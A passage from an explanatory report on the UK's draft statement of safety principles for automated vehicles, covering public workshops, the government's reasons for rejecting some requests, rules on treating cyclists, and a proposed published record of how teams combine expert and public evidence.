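The department also commissioned six workshops with 84 drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), participants watched a video about AVs, questioned an expert and worked through driving scenarios. Most accepted "careful and competent" as a benchmark once they understood that it meant better than the average driver, though many found the phrase vague. They described good driving more in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, than in terms of casualty figures. The department used this finding and similar answers to its call for evidence to justify basing the principles on behaviours.

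It turned down other requests and gave its reasons:

| Request | Main reasons for refusing |
|---|---|
| A standard higher than "careful and competent" | Nobody has defined or measured one, and going beyond international rules could delay AVs and their safety benefits |
| A numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions | Britain will have too few AVs for reliable statistics in the short to medium term, and collision figures arrive only after authorisation |
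| A separate principle on explainability | Other parts of the regulations can deal with it better |

Some workshop participants wanted a higher standard, and Tennant and colleagues found overwhelming public support for explainability. The government may be right to handle explainability elsewhere, but people need to know where. The technology trade association techUK has asked for a public map showing where the regulations address each major concern.

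Three of the ten draft principles apply directly to the cyclist. AVs should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users, and interact safely with those most at risk, which includes being "considerate around" cyclists. Writing for a law firm in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object that "considerate" sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard. The draft sets limits but does not specify how long an AV should wait or how much delay a wider pass is worth, so companies or later guidance will have to decide these trade-offs.

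As of December 2026, the statement is still a draft. The consultation closed in September, and techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported in October that the department would now analyse the responses. Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government planned to submit it in 2027.

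### What a team should publish

Anyone who combines expert and public evidence makes choices that the final setting conceals. A car that waits 45 seconds behind a cyclist gives no clue that most people wanted 30. A team should therefore publish a record with at least these entries:

| Entry | What to include | Invented example for the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Who supplied each reason, limit, fact and weight | Reasons from expert interviews and cyclists' focus groups; 1.5-metre minimum from the legislature; weights from a choice experiment |
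| Samples | Numbers, recruitment and missing groups | 18 experts; 1,128 members of the public, invited by post; too few disabled cyclists to analyse separately |
| Disagreements | Each group's result and its share of the sample | 70 percent would pass after 30 seconds and 30 percent after 80 |
| Combination rule | The rule, when the team chose it, and what other rules would have given | Average, chosen before the survey: 45 seconds. Majority: 30. Protecting the worst-off: 55 |
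| Overrides | What the team set aside, who decided and why | The safety director ruled out passing near bends, whatever the delay, because the sensors can't see far enough |
| Review | The date of the next review and what would bring it forward | After 12 months, or sooner if cyclists repeatedly report a problem that the list of reasons leaves out |

The reasons for an override have to be specific enough to challenge. If the safety director says the sensors' range is too short, an outside engineer can test it, and the company can lift the ban when it installs better sensors. A cyclist, passenger or regulator could not check a reason as vague as "adjusted for operational reasons".
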